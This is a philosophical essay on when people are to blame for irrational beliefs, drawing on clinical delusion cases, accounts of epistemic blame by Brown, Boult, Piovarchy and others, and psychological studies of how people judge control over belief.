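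Ray's sister Carol used to read two newspapers. One began to run long reports about melting ice, which frightened her, so she cancelled it and joined an online group where people mention the climate only to laugh about it. Five years later, everything she hears suggests that there is nothing to worry about. On Levy's account, her belief might now be a rational response to the evidence that reaches her. But like Helen with the doctor's letter, she kept evidence away because she was afraid of it, so she may be to blame for her belief even if it is rational. Simion would not call it rational, since the facts in the newspaper were still available to Carol after she stopped reading it.

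Many people's reasons are harder to identify than Carol's. Someone may join a group for company and absorb its opinions over several years without wanting to avoid the other side. They could not have foreseen much of this when they joined, so they have an excuse for those opinions until something gives them a reason to doubt the group. A person's real reason for trusting a source often becomes clearer when the source makes mistakes. If Carol gives up on a weather website after two bad forecasts but stays loyal to her group after years of failed predictions, she probably trusts the group for some reason other than a belief that it is reliable.

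## Delusion as a test case

Glen believes that an imposter has replaced his daughter, though nobody has misled him. Psychiatrists call this the Capgras delusion. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes delusions as "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", and Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, gives examples of how far this resistance can go. One patient insisted that his own hand belonged to his doctor. When the doctor asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, the patient answered that the doctor had three arms and so must have three hands. A woman went on believing that an acquaintance was in love with her after he told her on the phone that he could barely remember who she was.

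Most people think these patients are not to blame at all, even though they usually resist evidence more firmly than ordinary irrational believers do. If that verdict is right, resisting evidence more firmly does not always make people more blameworthy. Whatever explains the verdict may also excuse ordinary irrational believers such as Martin.

### Evidence that people with delusions can respond

McHugh excuses people with paranoid delusions because they cannot recognise the evidence against their delusions. He thinks this inability separates such delusions from merely irrational beliefs. But Flores argues from clinical evidence that people with nearly every kind of delusion keep the capacity to respond to evidence, although something masks that capacity.

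Some of the evidence comes from how patients handle objections. J.K., who believed that she was dead, admitted that she could feel her heart beating. She agreed that her doctors would not feel their hearts beat if they were dead, but concluded that her own case was unique. She could see why a heartbeat would normally count against her belief. Flores treats such cases as only moderate support, because J.K.'s exception for herself was not a rational response.

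Other patients changed their minds. LU also believed that she was dead. When researchers asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, she said that her grandmother's eyes were closed and that she was not moving. LU then acknowledged that she herself was moving and talking, and became less certain. Her delusion seemed to have gone within a week, but it may already have been fading, so this case cannot show that the conversation ended it. Robert Chapman, who recovered from persecutory delusions, describes working through the evidence by himself. He listed all the rational alternatives he could think of, and asked himself whether he had really seen something or only a "sign" of it.

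In cognitive behavioural therapy for delusions, a therapist helps the patient examine the evidence for the belief. Reviews have found that this weakens patients' conviction, though most of the effects are small to medium and in many cases the therapy does not work at all. Flores argues that a few sessions are unlikely to give anyone a new capacity to respond to evidence, so the patients who improve must have had it already.

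Todd Woodward and his colleagues have results that seem to point the other way. In the usual method, as Ward and Garety (2019) explain in *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, participants rate several interpretations of an ambiguous situation unrelated to delusions. They then receive details that count against an initially plausible interpretation. Participants with schizophrenia lower their rating of it less than others do. Woodward's team took this to mean that people with schizophrenia are less able to revise false convictions. Flores replies that they do revise, just not enough, and that they respond normally to evidence in favour of a belief. They also tend to find far-fetched explanations plausible, which gives them more ways to explain away contrary evidence.

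All this makes it doubtful that people with delusions generally lack the capacity, but we can infer less from it about any particular patient. Someone whose delusion ends as an injured brain heals may have regained the capacity, and we know least about the patients whom therapy doesn't help.

Flores leaves open whether it is ever appropriate to blame patients for their delusions. If patients can respond to reasons, other people can reason with them and hold them to standards, and should not treat them merely as problems to manage. If patients usually have this capacity, its absence cannot be why we excuse most of them.

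### Whether they could have believed otherwise

Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *The Ethics of Delusional Belief*, defend the usual verdict in a different way. They count someone as able to believe otherwise if the person could have done something with the evidence, such as reading a report or reasoning more carefully, that would have changed the belief. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

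1. If someone holds a belief partly because they were unable to believe otherwise, they are to blame for it only if they are responsible for that inability.
2. Many people with delusions hold them partly because they were unable to believe otherwise.
3. They are not responsible for this inability.
4. So they are not to blame for their delusions.

The first step avoids a problem that Peels faced. In the case where Helen's husband had swapped the doctor's letter for a forgery, opening it would not have changed her mind. But the swap was not why she held her belief, so she can still be to blame.

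The second step is harder to establish. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe three obstacles to believing otherwise. The first is a lack of alternatives. In one study, three quarters of the patients could not suggest any explanation of their experiences other than the delusion. The second is haste. In another study, people had to work out whether beads came from a jar of 85 pink and 15 green beads or from one with 15 pink and 85 green. Those with delusions decided after 2.22 beads on average, compared with 3.6 for healthy people and 4.58 for other patients. The third obstacle is a strong wish or emotion that favours the delusion.

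None of these clearly amounts to an inability. If the two jars are equally likely initially, two pink beads in a row make it about 97% likely that they came from the mostly pink jar, so stopping there is hasty at worst. Ward and Garety report that about half of people with delusions will accept that they might be mistaken. In *Inflexibility in Reasoning*, people with delusions were less willing than either people with depression or healthy people to change their conviction in response to imagined contrary evidence. But the groups did not differ significantly in accepting that they might be wrong, or in performance on the kind of task that Woodward used.

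Bortolotti and Miyazono allow that the ability may be only "significantly compromised". This fits the evidence better but weakens their argument, because a reduced ability seems to support reduced blame rather than no blame.

The obstacles would also excuse too many people. Bortolotti and Miyazono imagine a defence minister who wants so badly to believe that his army is honest that reading a report about fraud would not have changed his mind. They would say he was unable to believe otherwise, and Martin could say the same about his daughter's tests. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, which discusses delusions and conspiracy beliefs together, points out that the biases are also widespread among people with no clinical condition.

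### Self-deceived but excused

A car accident left a musician, B.X., with a severe head injury and unable to move his arms or legs. He could speak only through an electronic device. His partner left him, but over the following year he came to believe that she was still his faithful lover, and eventually that they had recently married. He sometimes said he needed to leave treatment and go home to his wife. He had no other psychotic symptoms. The belief gradually faded until he accepted that she was not coming back. Peter Butler, who reported the case in 2000, thought the delusion had protected B.X. from severe depression.

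Gibson, in *Self-deception in and out of illness*, uses this case to argue that a delusion can express the person who has it without the person being to blame:

1. B.X. had known that his partner was gone, and probably kept his belief by not consulting that part of his memory, because he wanted the belief to be true. So he deceived himself.
2. A belief that someone keeps in this way is attributable to them, unless they cannot respond to reasons at all or the belief does not come from their own will.
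3. B.X. understood his injuries and later recovered from the delusion, so he could respond to reasons. His belief also came from his own will, unlike a movement that someone makes because another person has pushed them.
4. So the belief is attributable to him.
5. But it may have been all that was holding him together, so he did not keep it out of malice or negligence.
6. So he has an excuse and is not to blame.

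Gibson compares B.X. to a person carrying valuable cargo who turns back on the only available path. Someone who turns back because of a hairy spider is a coward and is to blame if the cargo is lost. Someone who turns back because of a grizzly bear is not a coward and is not to blame. A vain academic who dismisses every criticism of his flimsy work as jealousy is like the person who met the spider, while B.X. is like the person who met the bear.

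The first step is partly guesswork, as Gibson more or less admits. The head injury may have damaged B.X.'s memory or judgement, and if it did, his wishes may have contributed less to the belief than Gibson supposes. The comparison with the bear may also mislead, because turning back from a bear seems justified rather than merely excused. The danger of collapse may have given B.X. a good reason not to think about his partner, but it was not evidence that she still loved him, so his belief remained irrational.

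Bortolotti and Miyazono add that such a delusion can help a person's thinking as well as their mood. Overwhelming distress impairs attention and memory and isolates people, so a comforting belief may keep them talking to others and learning. Bortolotti and Miyazono call a delusion epistemically innocent if adopting it prevents serious harm of this kind and no alternative belief is available to the person.

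### The same belief in a healthy man

Owen's partner left him last spring. She has told him twice that she is not coming back, and she lives with another man. Owen is healthy and does his job well. He believes that she is still devoted to him and wants him to prove himself. When she returned his books, he thought she was making an excuse to see him.

Most people would lose patience with Owen much sooner than with B.X., although the two men believe the same thing. McHugh could say that only Owen was able to respond to the evidence, but B.X. did eventually accept it, though he may have been unable to do so earlier if his brain was still healing. On Flores's view, both men have the capacity to respond, but something masks it. On Gibson's view, both beliefs may express the men who hold them. So on at least the last two views, something else must explain the difference in people's patience.

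A general loss of reasoning excuses the feverish shipowner, but it is not what excuses a person with a delusion. B.X. had only one delusion, and a person with the Capgras delusion may think quite normally about everything else.

Abnormal experience accounts for Glen much better. In the Capgras delusion, the brain still recognises a familiar face but no longer produces the feeling that normally goes with it, so Glen's daughter feels like a stranger every time he looks at her. Flores describes a stroke patient, HS, who had accepted that his left side was paralysed but still felt that he could get up and walk, and had to keep telling himself that he couldn't. Owen has no comparable experience. But nobody reports that B.X. had one either, and Gibson notes that some people with the same damage as Capgras patients never form the delusion.

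B.X. was probably in much greater distress than Owen. But if Owen had been close to suicide since she left, and this belief was all that kept him going, he would have much the same excuse, even without a brain injury or diagnosis. Distress cannot excuse every delusion, since people with delusions of grandeur often have high self-esteem and little depression.

Glen and B.X. are probably excused because they found the truth extremely hard to accept, for reasons that do not reflect badly on them. To accept it, Glen has to disbelieve what he feels whenever he sees his daughter, and B.X. had already lost almost everything else. This difficulty can excuse them even if they kept some capacity to respond to evidence. It also excuses some ordinary believers, including the suicidal Owen and perhaps Martin on the day the letter came, but only to the extent that they face a similar difficulty. It provides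 little excuse for the original Owen, who would mainly be disappointed, or for Walter, whose difficulty comes from pride.

### Acting on a delusion

An excuse for having a delusion does not automatically excuse what a person does because of it. *Delusions and Responsibility for Action* (Bortolotti, Broome and Mameli, 2013) discusses Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011. Two psychiatrists diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia. He had told them, for example, that he led an organisation of Knights Templar, which according to the police does not exist. A second pair diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder with pathological lying. Norwegian law at the time did not hold people accountable for a crime if they were psychotic when they committed it, so the diagnosis was crucial to whether he could be held accountable. The court held Breivik accountable and sentenced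 him to 21 years in prison.

Bortolotti and colleagues think a diagnosis alone should not settle such a question. People with the same diagnosis can behave very differently, and some with schizophrenia function well and can control their delusions to some extent. The answer should depend on whether the illness impaired the particular decision to commit the crime. Breivik's belief in his own special role helps explain the murders, but so do racist beliefs that he shared with many people who had no delusions. Someone with all these beliefs could have joined a political party or campaigned instead.

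Bortolotti and colleagues compare him with Bill, a young man with schizophrenia who attacked his neighbour after hallucinating that the neighbour was making loud noises and insulting him. Even if the noise had been real, Bill would have been wrong to attack, and should have complained or called the police. They conclude that delusions are neither necessary nor sufficient for criminal insanity.

Asking what would have been right if the delusion were true can also count in the person's favour. Bortolotti and Miyazono mention George, who attacks his neighbours because he has a delusion that they are trying to kill him. If they really had been, he might have been acting in self-defence, so his delusion excuses him much more than Bill's hallucinations excuse Bill. The question also leaves out any other effects of the illness. If Bill's condition had weakened his self-control as well as making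 him hear insults, he would have an excuse that a healthy man with a noisy neighbour lacks. A court could not learn this from a diagnosis of schizophrenia alone.

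## What blame for a belief consists in

Most irrational beliefs lead to nothing as serious as Bill's attack on his neighbour, and many do no harm. Bernard, a historian, made his name in 1991 by arguing that a monk called Aldric wrote an anonymous chronicle. Ten years ago an archivist found the monastery's death roll, which shows that Aldric died in 1203, but the chronicle opens with a flood in 1214. Bernard says that whoever kept the roll must have confused two monks, although he trusts such rolls when they count against other people's theories. He is vain about his discovery and can't bear to give it up. Nobody else is working on the chronicle, and nobody will be worse off if he believes for the rest of his life that Aldric wrote it.

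Nora, who has the office next to Bernard's, thinks his belief is irrational. He is healthy, knows the evidence and has had ten years to think about it, so she also judges that he is responsible and has no excuse. She could judge all this and still not blame him. As Boult explains in *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame*, R. Jay Wallace compares this to the difference between judging opera valuable and valuing it. We would doubt that someone valued opera if they felt nothing at the prospect of hearing one. Wallace thinks blame likewise requires an emotion such as resentment or indignation.

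Resentment seems far too strong a reaction to Bernard, who has done nothing to Nora. Boult (2024) describes the resulting puzzle in the book *Epistemic Blame*. The more a response resembles blame, the less it seems to suit a purely intellectual failing.

### Wishing he had believed better

In 2020 Jessica Brown proposed an account of epistemic blame that does without strong emotions. It adapts George Sher's theory of moral blame, and Boult (2023), in *The Significance of Epistemic Blame*, describes it in detail. On this account, Nora blames Bernard if:

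1. she believes that he has culpably breached an epistemic norm, such as the norm against dogmatically holding a belief against one's evidence;
2. she wants him not to have breached it;
3. this belief and desire together dispose her to react in ways typical of blame, for instance by getting annoyed, rebuking him, or trying to make him appreciate the evidence.

The desire is supposed to make blame more than a negative evaluation. People tend to get annoyed when they can't have what they want, and to try for the next best thing. Nora can't change what Bernard has believed for ten years, but she may be able to make him look at the death roll properly now. She only has to want Bernard not to have believed badly about Aldric, and she may want this only slightly. Brown does not assume that people want everyone to have true beliefs about everything, which would be implausible, since hardly anyone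 cares how many eights there are on a page of the phone book. Brown thinks epistemic blame is usually milder than moral blame because the desires behind it are usually weaker.

Boult objects that someone can have the belief and the desire without blaming anyone. Boult's example, adapted from one of Angela Smith's, is a mother who believes her son is at fault for not studying carefully for an exam. She wishes he hadn't failed in this way, because it will make his life harder, but she is only sad. Nora might feel the same if she were fond of Bernard. Brown could reply that the mother is disposed to rebuke her son and that sadness gets in the way. But another mother with the same belief and desire might be furious with her son, and the desire they share can't explain the difference.

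People also seem able to blame without the desire. In another of Boult's cases, Tim scolds his old roommate Bob for believing what he reads in tabloids, but the two compete over everything and Tim is delighted by each new mistake. Brown can say that Tim has a weak desire for Bob to believe well, which his rivalry outweighs. That may be true of some rivals, but if Brown says this about every such case, the account becomes hard to test, because we could attribute a hidden desire to anyone who blames and seems pleased.

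### Trusting him less

Boult's own account starts from T. M. Scanlon's theory of moral blame. Suppose a friend promises to meet you at the airport and doesn't turn up, with no good excuse. You judge that his attitude towards you falls short of what friendship requires. You may then stop relying on his promises or taking pleasure in his successes. For Scanlon, blaming him consists in this judgement together with the changes it makes appropriate, whether or not you are also angry.

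Boult argues that people also have epistemic relationships, which consist of intentions and expectations about each other as thinkers and sources of information. Even strangers ask each other where the nearest petrol station is and expect a true answer unless they have reason to doubt it. If Nora judges that Bernard has fallen short of what such a relationship requires, and therefore stops taking his word about Aldric, she blames him. She may also become wary of what he says about any document that bears on his own work, while still trusting him about train times.

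The judgement matters because people often lower their expectations of someone without blaming them. If Nora merely discovered that Bernard knew less about medieval floods than she had assumed, she would stop asking him about them, but she wouldn't think he had let anyone down.

This account has the advantage of explaining why the same mistake can call for different responses. Boult discusses an example of Rettler's in which a teacher of critical thinking blames a student for reasoning that he will probably meet a celebrity soon because he never has before. The teacher may expect a little less of him in class and feel less enthusiasm about his progress, but these responses would make no sense if a stranger on a bus made the same mistake. A scientist who overlooks evidence out of laziness may also deserve stronger blame than a layperson who does the same. Nora can expect more of Bernard than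 of a retired postman who read his book and believed it.

After ten years, Nora may have no trust left to withdraw from Bernard's views about Aldric. Boult considers a man whose husband forgets their anniversary flowers for the seventh year in a row. The man may blame his husband by reaffirming the expectations he lowered years ago. If he doesn't do that, Boult denies that he blames his husband anew. This seems right about Nora too. She can go on blaming Bernard without doing anything new each time he mentions Aldric.

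### People with an excuse

The discussion of Buckley's Diligent Doug raised the difficulty that we often trust people less without blaming them. In *Scepticism about Epistemic Blame*, Smartt lists people who believe a lot of nonsense, including a four-year-old, someone who grew up in a cult, and someone whose morning coffee was drugged. We should rely on all of them less, but it would be wrong to blame them for what they believe.

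Piovarchy argues in *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification* that Boult's account cannot distinguish these people from the blameworthy. Suppose a small stroke, rather than vanity, had left Bernard unable to judge evidence about dates. Nora ought then to trust him even less than she does now. If the relationship requires reliability, he would fall short just as much.

Boult replied in 2024 that people in good epistemic relationships expect each other to avoid failings *unless they have a legitimate excuse*. Losing trust in someone therefore counts as blame only if one judges them culpable. Piovarchy thinks this creates a new problem, because the account cannot distinguish a bad belief with an excuse from a good belief. Bernard has an excuse after the stroke, so he would have met Nora's expectations, just as a historian whose belief fits the evidence has. The account also needs a separate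 theory of who has an excuse, and Piovarchy suspects that, given such a theory, the relationship would explain nothing further.

The need for a separate theory seems a less serious problem than Piovarchy suggests. Boult points out in a 2021 survey article, also called *Epistemic Blame*, that explaining what blame is and explaining who deserves it are different tasks. He could take an account of excuses from someone else, perhaps one based on whether Bernard was able to respond to the evidence and had a fair chance to. But the relationship would then explain much less than it does for Scanlon, who also uses it to explain excuses.

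On Scanlon's theory, an excuse often works by showing that the person lacked the bad attitude their behaviour suggested. If a friend promises to help you move house and falls into a coma, you can't judge how much they care from their absence. Piovarchy argues that this explanation doesn't work for beliefs. Most people who believe badly are trying to get things right, and their beliefs reflect their view of the evidence rather than their attitude towards other people. If blame required a bad attitude towards others, nearly all of them would be blameless.

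In a footnote, Piovarchy allows a possible exception for motivated reasoning, where what people care about does influence what they believe. Bernard's case fits this exception. His belief in Aldric suggests that he cares more about having been right in 1991 than about being a historian others can rely on, though he has probably never compared the two and would deny it. If a stroke had caused the belief, it wouldn't suggest this. So Boult's account may distinguish blameworthy people from excused ones when a motive explains the belief, even if it can't do so for honest blunders.

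### Whether calling it irrational is enough

Smartt doubts that epistemic blame exists. Part of the argument relies on Sinan Dogramaci's theory of why people call beliefs rational or irrational. Nobody can check everything personally, so people need to know whose word to take. If Nora says that Amy's belief that some berries are poisonous is rational, she marks Amy as someone to trust about berries. If she calls Bernard's belief about Aldric irrational, she warns others not to rely on Bernard on that subject and pressures him to do better. Since epistemic evaluation already does both, Smartt sees no reason to add a kind of blame that does the same.

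Smartt also thinks that Brown misdescribes how people react. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but Smartt feels nothing about this and doesn't wish that Lewis had done better. Stronger reactions usually have another cause, such as the damage a politician does by ignoring climate evidence. Smartt adds that Brown's account would generalise too easily. We may wish that a friend who never saves for retirement were more sensible, and tell him so, but it seems odd to call this a special "prudential blame".

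Piovarchy (2025), in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, answers that the argument about evaluation would also make moral blame redundant, which nobody accepts, since calling someone callous puts pressure on them too. Evaluation and blame can also occur separately. Nora could call Bernard irrational and still rely on him, or she could blame him without ever telling anyone. People also say things like "He's too irrational to rely on, but I don't blame him", which would be puzzling if blame added nothing to the evaluation. As for Lewis's street, Piovarchy suggests that we don't care about that mistake. Politicians can likewise be to blame for a scandal even if someone who is tired of politics feels nothing about it.

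The remark about not blaming him is weaker evidence than it seems. It may only mean that the person is unreliable through no fault of his own, and we can judge fault without blaming. Nora's reaction to Bernard is better evidence. If she says, "Oh, come on, you'd never let a student get away with that," she does more than evaluate him. She addresses him as someone who knows better, and she expects an answer. This seems to be a mild sort of blame.

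Matheson and Milam raise a different challenge. They accept that people blame each other for non-moral failures but deny that this blame is ever justified. They argue that blame loses its appeal once we remove everything of moral significance from a case. Piovarchy replies by imagining philosophers who believe that only intellectual, athletic and artistic failures deserve blame. These philosophers could explain away our blame for murder by pointing out that murderers often reason hastily, and then ask for an example with no such failure. Their method would not persuade us, so we shouldn't expect a similar one to settle whether Nora may blame Bernard.

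Piovarchy still has to explain why there is no special kind of blame for breaking the rules of office furniture. The reason is that blame upholds norms that a community treats as having real authority. People need reliable information from one another, much as they need decent treatment, which gives norms of belief an authority that norms about furniture lack. On Piovarchy's account, the practice of epistemic blame teaches people to respond to evidence, at first because they want to avoid an unpleasant reaction and later because they care about the norm itself. Blaming Bernard could then be justified even if he is too old to change, just as a judge punishes a particular thief because he stole, even though the legal system may exist to deter theft.

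### Being ashamed of a belief

Hazlett's *From Doxastic Blame to Doxastic Shame* (2024) avoids the question of whether people are responsible for their beliefs. Hazlett accepts that people deserve blame only for what they are responsible for, but argues that shame doesn't require responsibility. It is fitting to be ashamed of something only if it falls short of what others may legitimately expect, and a person can fall short without being responsible. For example, a prominent historian who is about to give a lecture might realise that she has forgotten basic facts about her subject, though she did nothing to cause this. Hazlett thinks the historian has nothing to feel guilty about, but that her shame is fitting because her audience expected her to know.

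Hazlett's main example of a shameful belief is the belief that white Americans face more discrimination than other Americans. It is absurd, it may come from laziness, gullibility or wishful thinking, and white supremacists hold it too. Irrationality alone doesn't make a belief shameful, since nobody needs to be ashamed of believing, after a careless count, that there are 32 specks of dust on their desk.

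Bernard seems to have something to be ashamed of, since a historian should be able to read a death roll even if it hurts his reputation. However, Hazlett points out that a person can hardly be ashamed of a belief and still hold it, because finding it shameful already involves doubting it. Fear of shame can affect Bernard before he doubts his theory. If he begins to suspect that his colleagues find it ridiculous, he may recheck the roll, and the evidence may then change his mind.

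Ridicule could easily go wrong with a vain man like Bernard. He clings to his theory partly because admitting he has been wrong for so long would be humiliating, and ridicule would make it worse. Hazlett also recognises that shaming rarely moves people who have a low opinion of whoever is shaming them. Bernard might listen to the archivist's old teacher and ignore the archivist.

Shame is also probably less independent of excuses than Hazlett suggests. If a stroke had made the lecturer forget her subject, most people would tell her that she had nothing to be ashamed of. Hazlett could say that nobody can legitimately expect her to remember after a stroke. But then we need to know which causes of a failing cancel the expectation, and this is very close to asking which causes excuse the failing.

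### Moral blame for what a belief leads to

So far Nora has blamed Bernard only for thinking badly. According to Boult's survey, Cassam thinks it too moralistic to assume that everyone who deserves blame for an intellectual fault also deserves moral blame. Cardiff University's *Can People Be Epistemically Blameworthy?*, a post drawing on Piovarchy's work, describes the temptation to exaggerate a belief's harm to justify one's annoyance with the believer. Nora would be giving in to that temptation if she announced that Bernard was undermining public trust in history.

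Suppose, though, that Bernard sits on a committee that awards research grants. He turns down a young scholar because she accepts the death roll, and she loses a year's salary. He has done her an injustice, and Nora can blame him morally for the decision. His sincere belief in Aldric does little to excuse him. A belief may also deserve moral criticism for what it could easily have led to. Smartt compares this to drunk driving, which is wrong even when the driver hits no one.

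Bernard could instead be at fault for how he inquired. Before the committee meets, a colleague sends him a new study of the roll, and he throws it away unread. He owed the applicant a fair hearing, so he is to blame for not reading it, even if the other members outvote him and she gets her grant. This is the kind of fault Peels's theory identifies, and the blame is for an omission.

Whether a belief can deserve moral blame in its own right is much more controversial. In an example from Boult's survey, Tara is fed up with the world and comes to believe there is no point in respecting other people's feelings. She hasn't acted on this and has no plans to, but her sister Toni blames her for even thinking it. Most people would find Toni's reaction natural. Tara's belief is about how to treat people in general, but the harder cases concern beliefs about one person.

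### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about. The wrong lies in what the believer thinks of that person, even if the believer never says or does anything. Smartt describes this as the view that unexpressed attitudes can violate moral norms. This view explains why the woman whose friend once suspected her of stealing may still want an apology, even though he never accused her.

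The main objection is that some beliefs that seem to wrong people fit the evidence well. In "Doxastic Wronging" (2019), Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. At a reception he proudly resists the wine, but the speaker spills some on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he gets home and concludes that he has been drinking. He is understandably hurt, but her conclusion seems reasonable. If morality forbids her belief, she apparently has to choose between wronging her husband and ignoring her evidence. Smartt mentions a similar tension when people use statistics about a group to judge one of its members.

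Basu and Schroeder answer that people need more evidence to justify a belief that might wrong someone. The smell of wine would be enough if nothing depended on it, but it isn't enough for her to conclude that her husband has broken his promise. She should ask him first. This is plausible when the stained sleeve is her only evidence. But if three trustworthy friends also told her they had seen him drinking, hardly anyone would think she wronged him by believing them, even if they were mistaken.

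Basu's view better explains the woman's complaint about a suspicion that can no longer affect how her friend treats her. Saying that such beliefs are only dangerous, because people tend to treat others badly when they think badly of them, doesn't explain that complaint. Basu's view also has less trouble with irrational beliefs than with rational ones, because the evidence and the other person's interests both count against the belief. If Bernard believed, without any grounds, that the archivist had forged the death roll out of spite, she could reasonably feel wronged, and he could treat her fairly without giving up anything he had reason to believe. His belief about Aldric isn't about anyone living, so it wrongs nobody, unless the real author still has a claim to the credit after eight hundred years.

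Schmidt (2024), in *Doxastic Dilemmas and Epistemic Blame*, connects irrationality itself with moral blame, but first keeps the two apart. Kindness may give you a good reason to make yourself believe, without evidence, that your friend is the best candidate for a job. Schmidt thinks this reason does not rule out epistemic blame for the resulting belief, because we use such blame to keep track of whom to trust. The same holds for the man who made himself dogmatic to free a hostage, on Schmidt's view.

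In "Blameworthiness for Non-Culpable Attitudes" (2022), however, Schmidt argues that an attitude can damage a relationship in a way that makes sense of apology and forgiveness, even if there was nothing the person should have done to avoid the attitude. An irrational belief can do this. Suppose Bernard and Nora have been friends for thirty years, and his wounded pride leads him to believe that she accepts the death roll only because she envies him. The belief injures her partly because it is irrational. If she had often behaved enviously, she could hardly complain that he had noticed, but she has given him no reason to think it. She could expect an apology whether or not he had skipped some step that would have prevented the belief.

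This is a good argument that irrationality can help make a belief morally blameworthy, but it doesn't show that irrationality is enough. Bernard's belief in Aldric comes from the same pride and ignores even better evidence, yet Nora has nothing to forgive him for. In the other case, she would resent how little her friendship counted when he judged her.

### Who may blame him

Even if Bernard deserves blame, Nora may not be the right person to blame him. Suppose she dated a church window to the 1320s in 1998. Tests on the lead have since shown that she was off by a century, and she dismisses them for no better reason than Bernard has for dismissing the death roll. If she scolds him about Aldric, he can ask what right she has to criticize him. This does nothing to defend his theory, but many philosophers think it is a good reply because she lacks the standing to blame him.

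Cunningham (2024), in *Epistemically Hypocritical Blame*, defines the fault precisely. A person's epistemic blame is hypocritical if three conditions hold:

1. They culpably fail to follow an epistemic norm.
2. They wrongly fail to judge themselves blameworthy for this, and would refuse blame from others.
3. They judge someone else blameworthy for failing to follow the same norm in similar circumstances.

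Having made the same mistake does not make someone a hypocrite. If Nora said, "I was just as bad about my window, and it took me years to admit it," she would probably be the best person to talk to him.

Cunningham argues that hypocrites are inconsistent, because they treat a norm as worth respecting when others breach it but not when they breach it themselves. People are entitled to blame each other for their beliefs because they share standards. By making an exception for herself, Nora opts out of those standards and loses that entitlement. On Cunningham's view, she loses even the right to judge privately that Bernard is blameworthy.

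That last claim is hard to accept. Nora has excellent evidence that Bernard is at fault, and Cunningham grants that in a way the hypocrite's judgement of the other person is right. If Nora's attitudes are inconsistent, she ought to change the mistaken one, which is her opinion of herself. Giving up her opinion of Bernard would make her consistent by adding a second error. It seems more reasonable that she may go on thinking he is to blame but should say nothing until she has dealt with her window. (Some philosophers, including Macalester Bell, doubt that blamers need any special standing.)

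Bernard might also tell Nora to mind her own business. His belief harms nobody, so it isn't obvious what gives her a right to complain. Boult's answer, as Cunningham reports it, is that members of an epistemic community are entitled to expect certain things of each other as thinkers, and that a person has standing when someone unjustifiably disappoints these expectations. Nora can easily meet this condition, because historians in the same department depend on each other's judgement about documents. A passenger who overhears Bernard talking about Aldric on a train has a much weaker claim, although the passenger too may ask people for information and expect a sensible answer. Bernard's sister knows that he is wrong, but she can reasonably avoid the subject of Aldric, because she never asks him about history and only wants a pleasant lunch.

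## How ordinary people judge irrational believers

Bernard's sister keeps quiet about Aldric, but people criticise each other's beliefs all the time, and several philosophers treat this practice as evidence. Smith points to the demands for justification that people make in everyday life, and Schmidt appeals to the ways they blame one another. Roughly, the argument is:

1. People regularly blame each other for their beliefs, and they are often right to.
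2. Nobody can believe something just by deciding to.
3. So people can be to blame for things that are not under their voluntary control.

How much this proves depends on why people blame each other. If villagers blame a woman for a hailstorm because they think she is a witch, their blame isn't evidence that anyone can be responsible for the weather. Psychologists have recently begun to study what people assume when they judge someone for a belief.

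### How much control people see in others

In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, Cusimano and Goodwin (2017) gave 143 students short descriptions of what someone did, felt or thought, and asked them to rate how much control the person had from 1 to 7. Beliefs averaged 4.54, between reactions such as sneezing and shivering (2.51) and intentional acts such as eating (5.98).

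Longer stories produced much the same pattern. In one of them, Katy hopes to go to medical school but runs out of time in a chemistry exam and has to guess the whole last page. Different participants read that she shivers in the cold as she leaves, that she comes to believe her professor deserves a poor evaluation, or that she fills out a negative one on her phone. Among 149 people who read such stories, control over beliefs averaged 5.09, compared with 2.09 for reactions like shivering and 6.32 for intentional acts. Another 146 people rated whether the person had chosen the belief, and their average was 5.43. (Whether a professor deserves a bad evaluation is partly a matter of opinion. People see less control over beliefs that the evidence strongly supports.)

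In the student sample, participants held others most responsible for the kinds of mental state they thought most controllable, with a correlation of 0.98 across 28 kinds. This correlation compares averages, so it doesn't establish that individual participants inferred responsibility from control. They might instead have decided that someone was responsible and then assumed that the person had control.

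*People judge others to have more voluntary control over beliefs* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) reports seven studies in which participants thought other people more able to choose their beliefs than they were themselves, even when the other person held exactly the same belief or was their best friend or partner. Participants rated, for example, whether someone who believes that humans are warming the climate could choose to believe the opposite. The studies had more than 3,500 participants in total, according to *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (Dolan, 2020).

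People's explanations differed too. They were more likely to mention the evidence for a belief when it was their own, and more likely to say something general, such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything," when it was someone else's.

### Blame that may rest on a mistake

These findings are awkward for anyone who cites ordinary practice as evidence that blame doesn't require control. As Cusimano and Goodwin mention, Alston thought that people blame each other for unjustified beliefs because they take belief to be voluntary. If he was right, ordinary people agree with him that blame requires control, but they are wrong about how much control believers have. Their practice would then not support Smith and Hieronymi, just as the villagers' anger does not show that people can be responsible for hail.

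Cusimano told Dolan that people's sense of having little control over their own beliefs is probably closer to the truth, though psychologists have not settled the matter. But people may underestimate that control. When they ask themselves whether they could give up a belief, they usually think of the evidence that persuaded them, and while they do, the belief seems unavoidable. So if Martin sincerely said that he can't help believing his daughter is well, that would be poor evidence that he could not reconsider.

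What people mean by control also matters. In *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2024) asked 721 people about characters similar to Clifford's shipowner. One is a captain whose old, damaged boat takes on water even in good conditions. A storm is coming, and in one version he immediately comes to believe that it would be safe to sail into it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that such a character could hold various beliefs. They mostly agreed that he could keep an irrational belief if he refused to stop and think (5.22), but not if he stopped to think (2.94). They also thought that thinking would enable him to adopt the rational belief (5.61).

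In another of their experiments, with 570 people, a captain expects a storm, wishes he didn't, and then hears a forecast of clear weather. Participants thought it would be easier for him to come to believe the forecast by thinking about it if the weather station was reliable (4.25, where 7 meant extremely easy) than if it wasn't (3.40). So at least when people consider a particular case in detail, they don't assume that anyone can believe anything. They think others can decide whether to reason, but not what they will conclude.

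This is fairly close to what Peels and Odoj say, and it means that much ordinary blame could still be justified even if nobody believes at will. But it supports theories that require some kind of control, not the claim that blame requires none.

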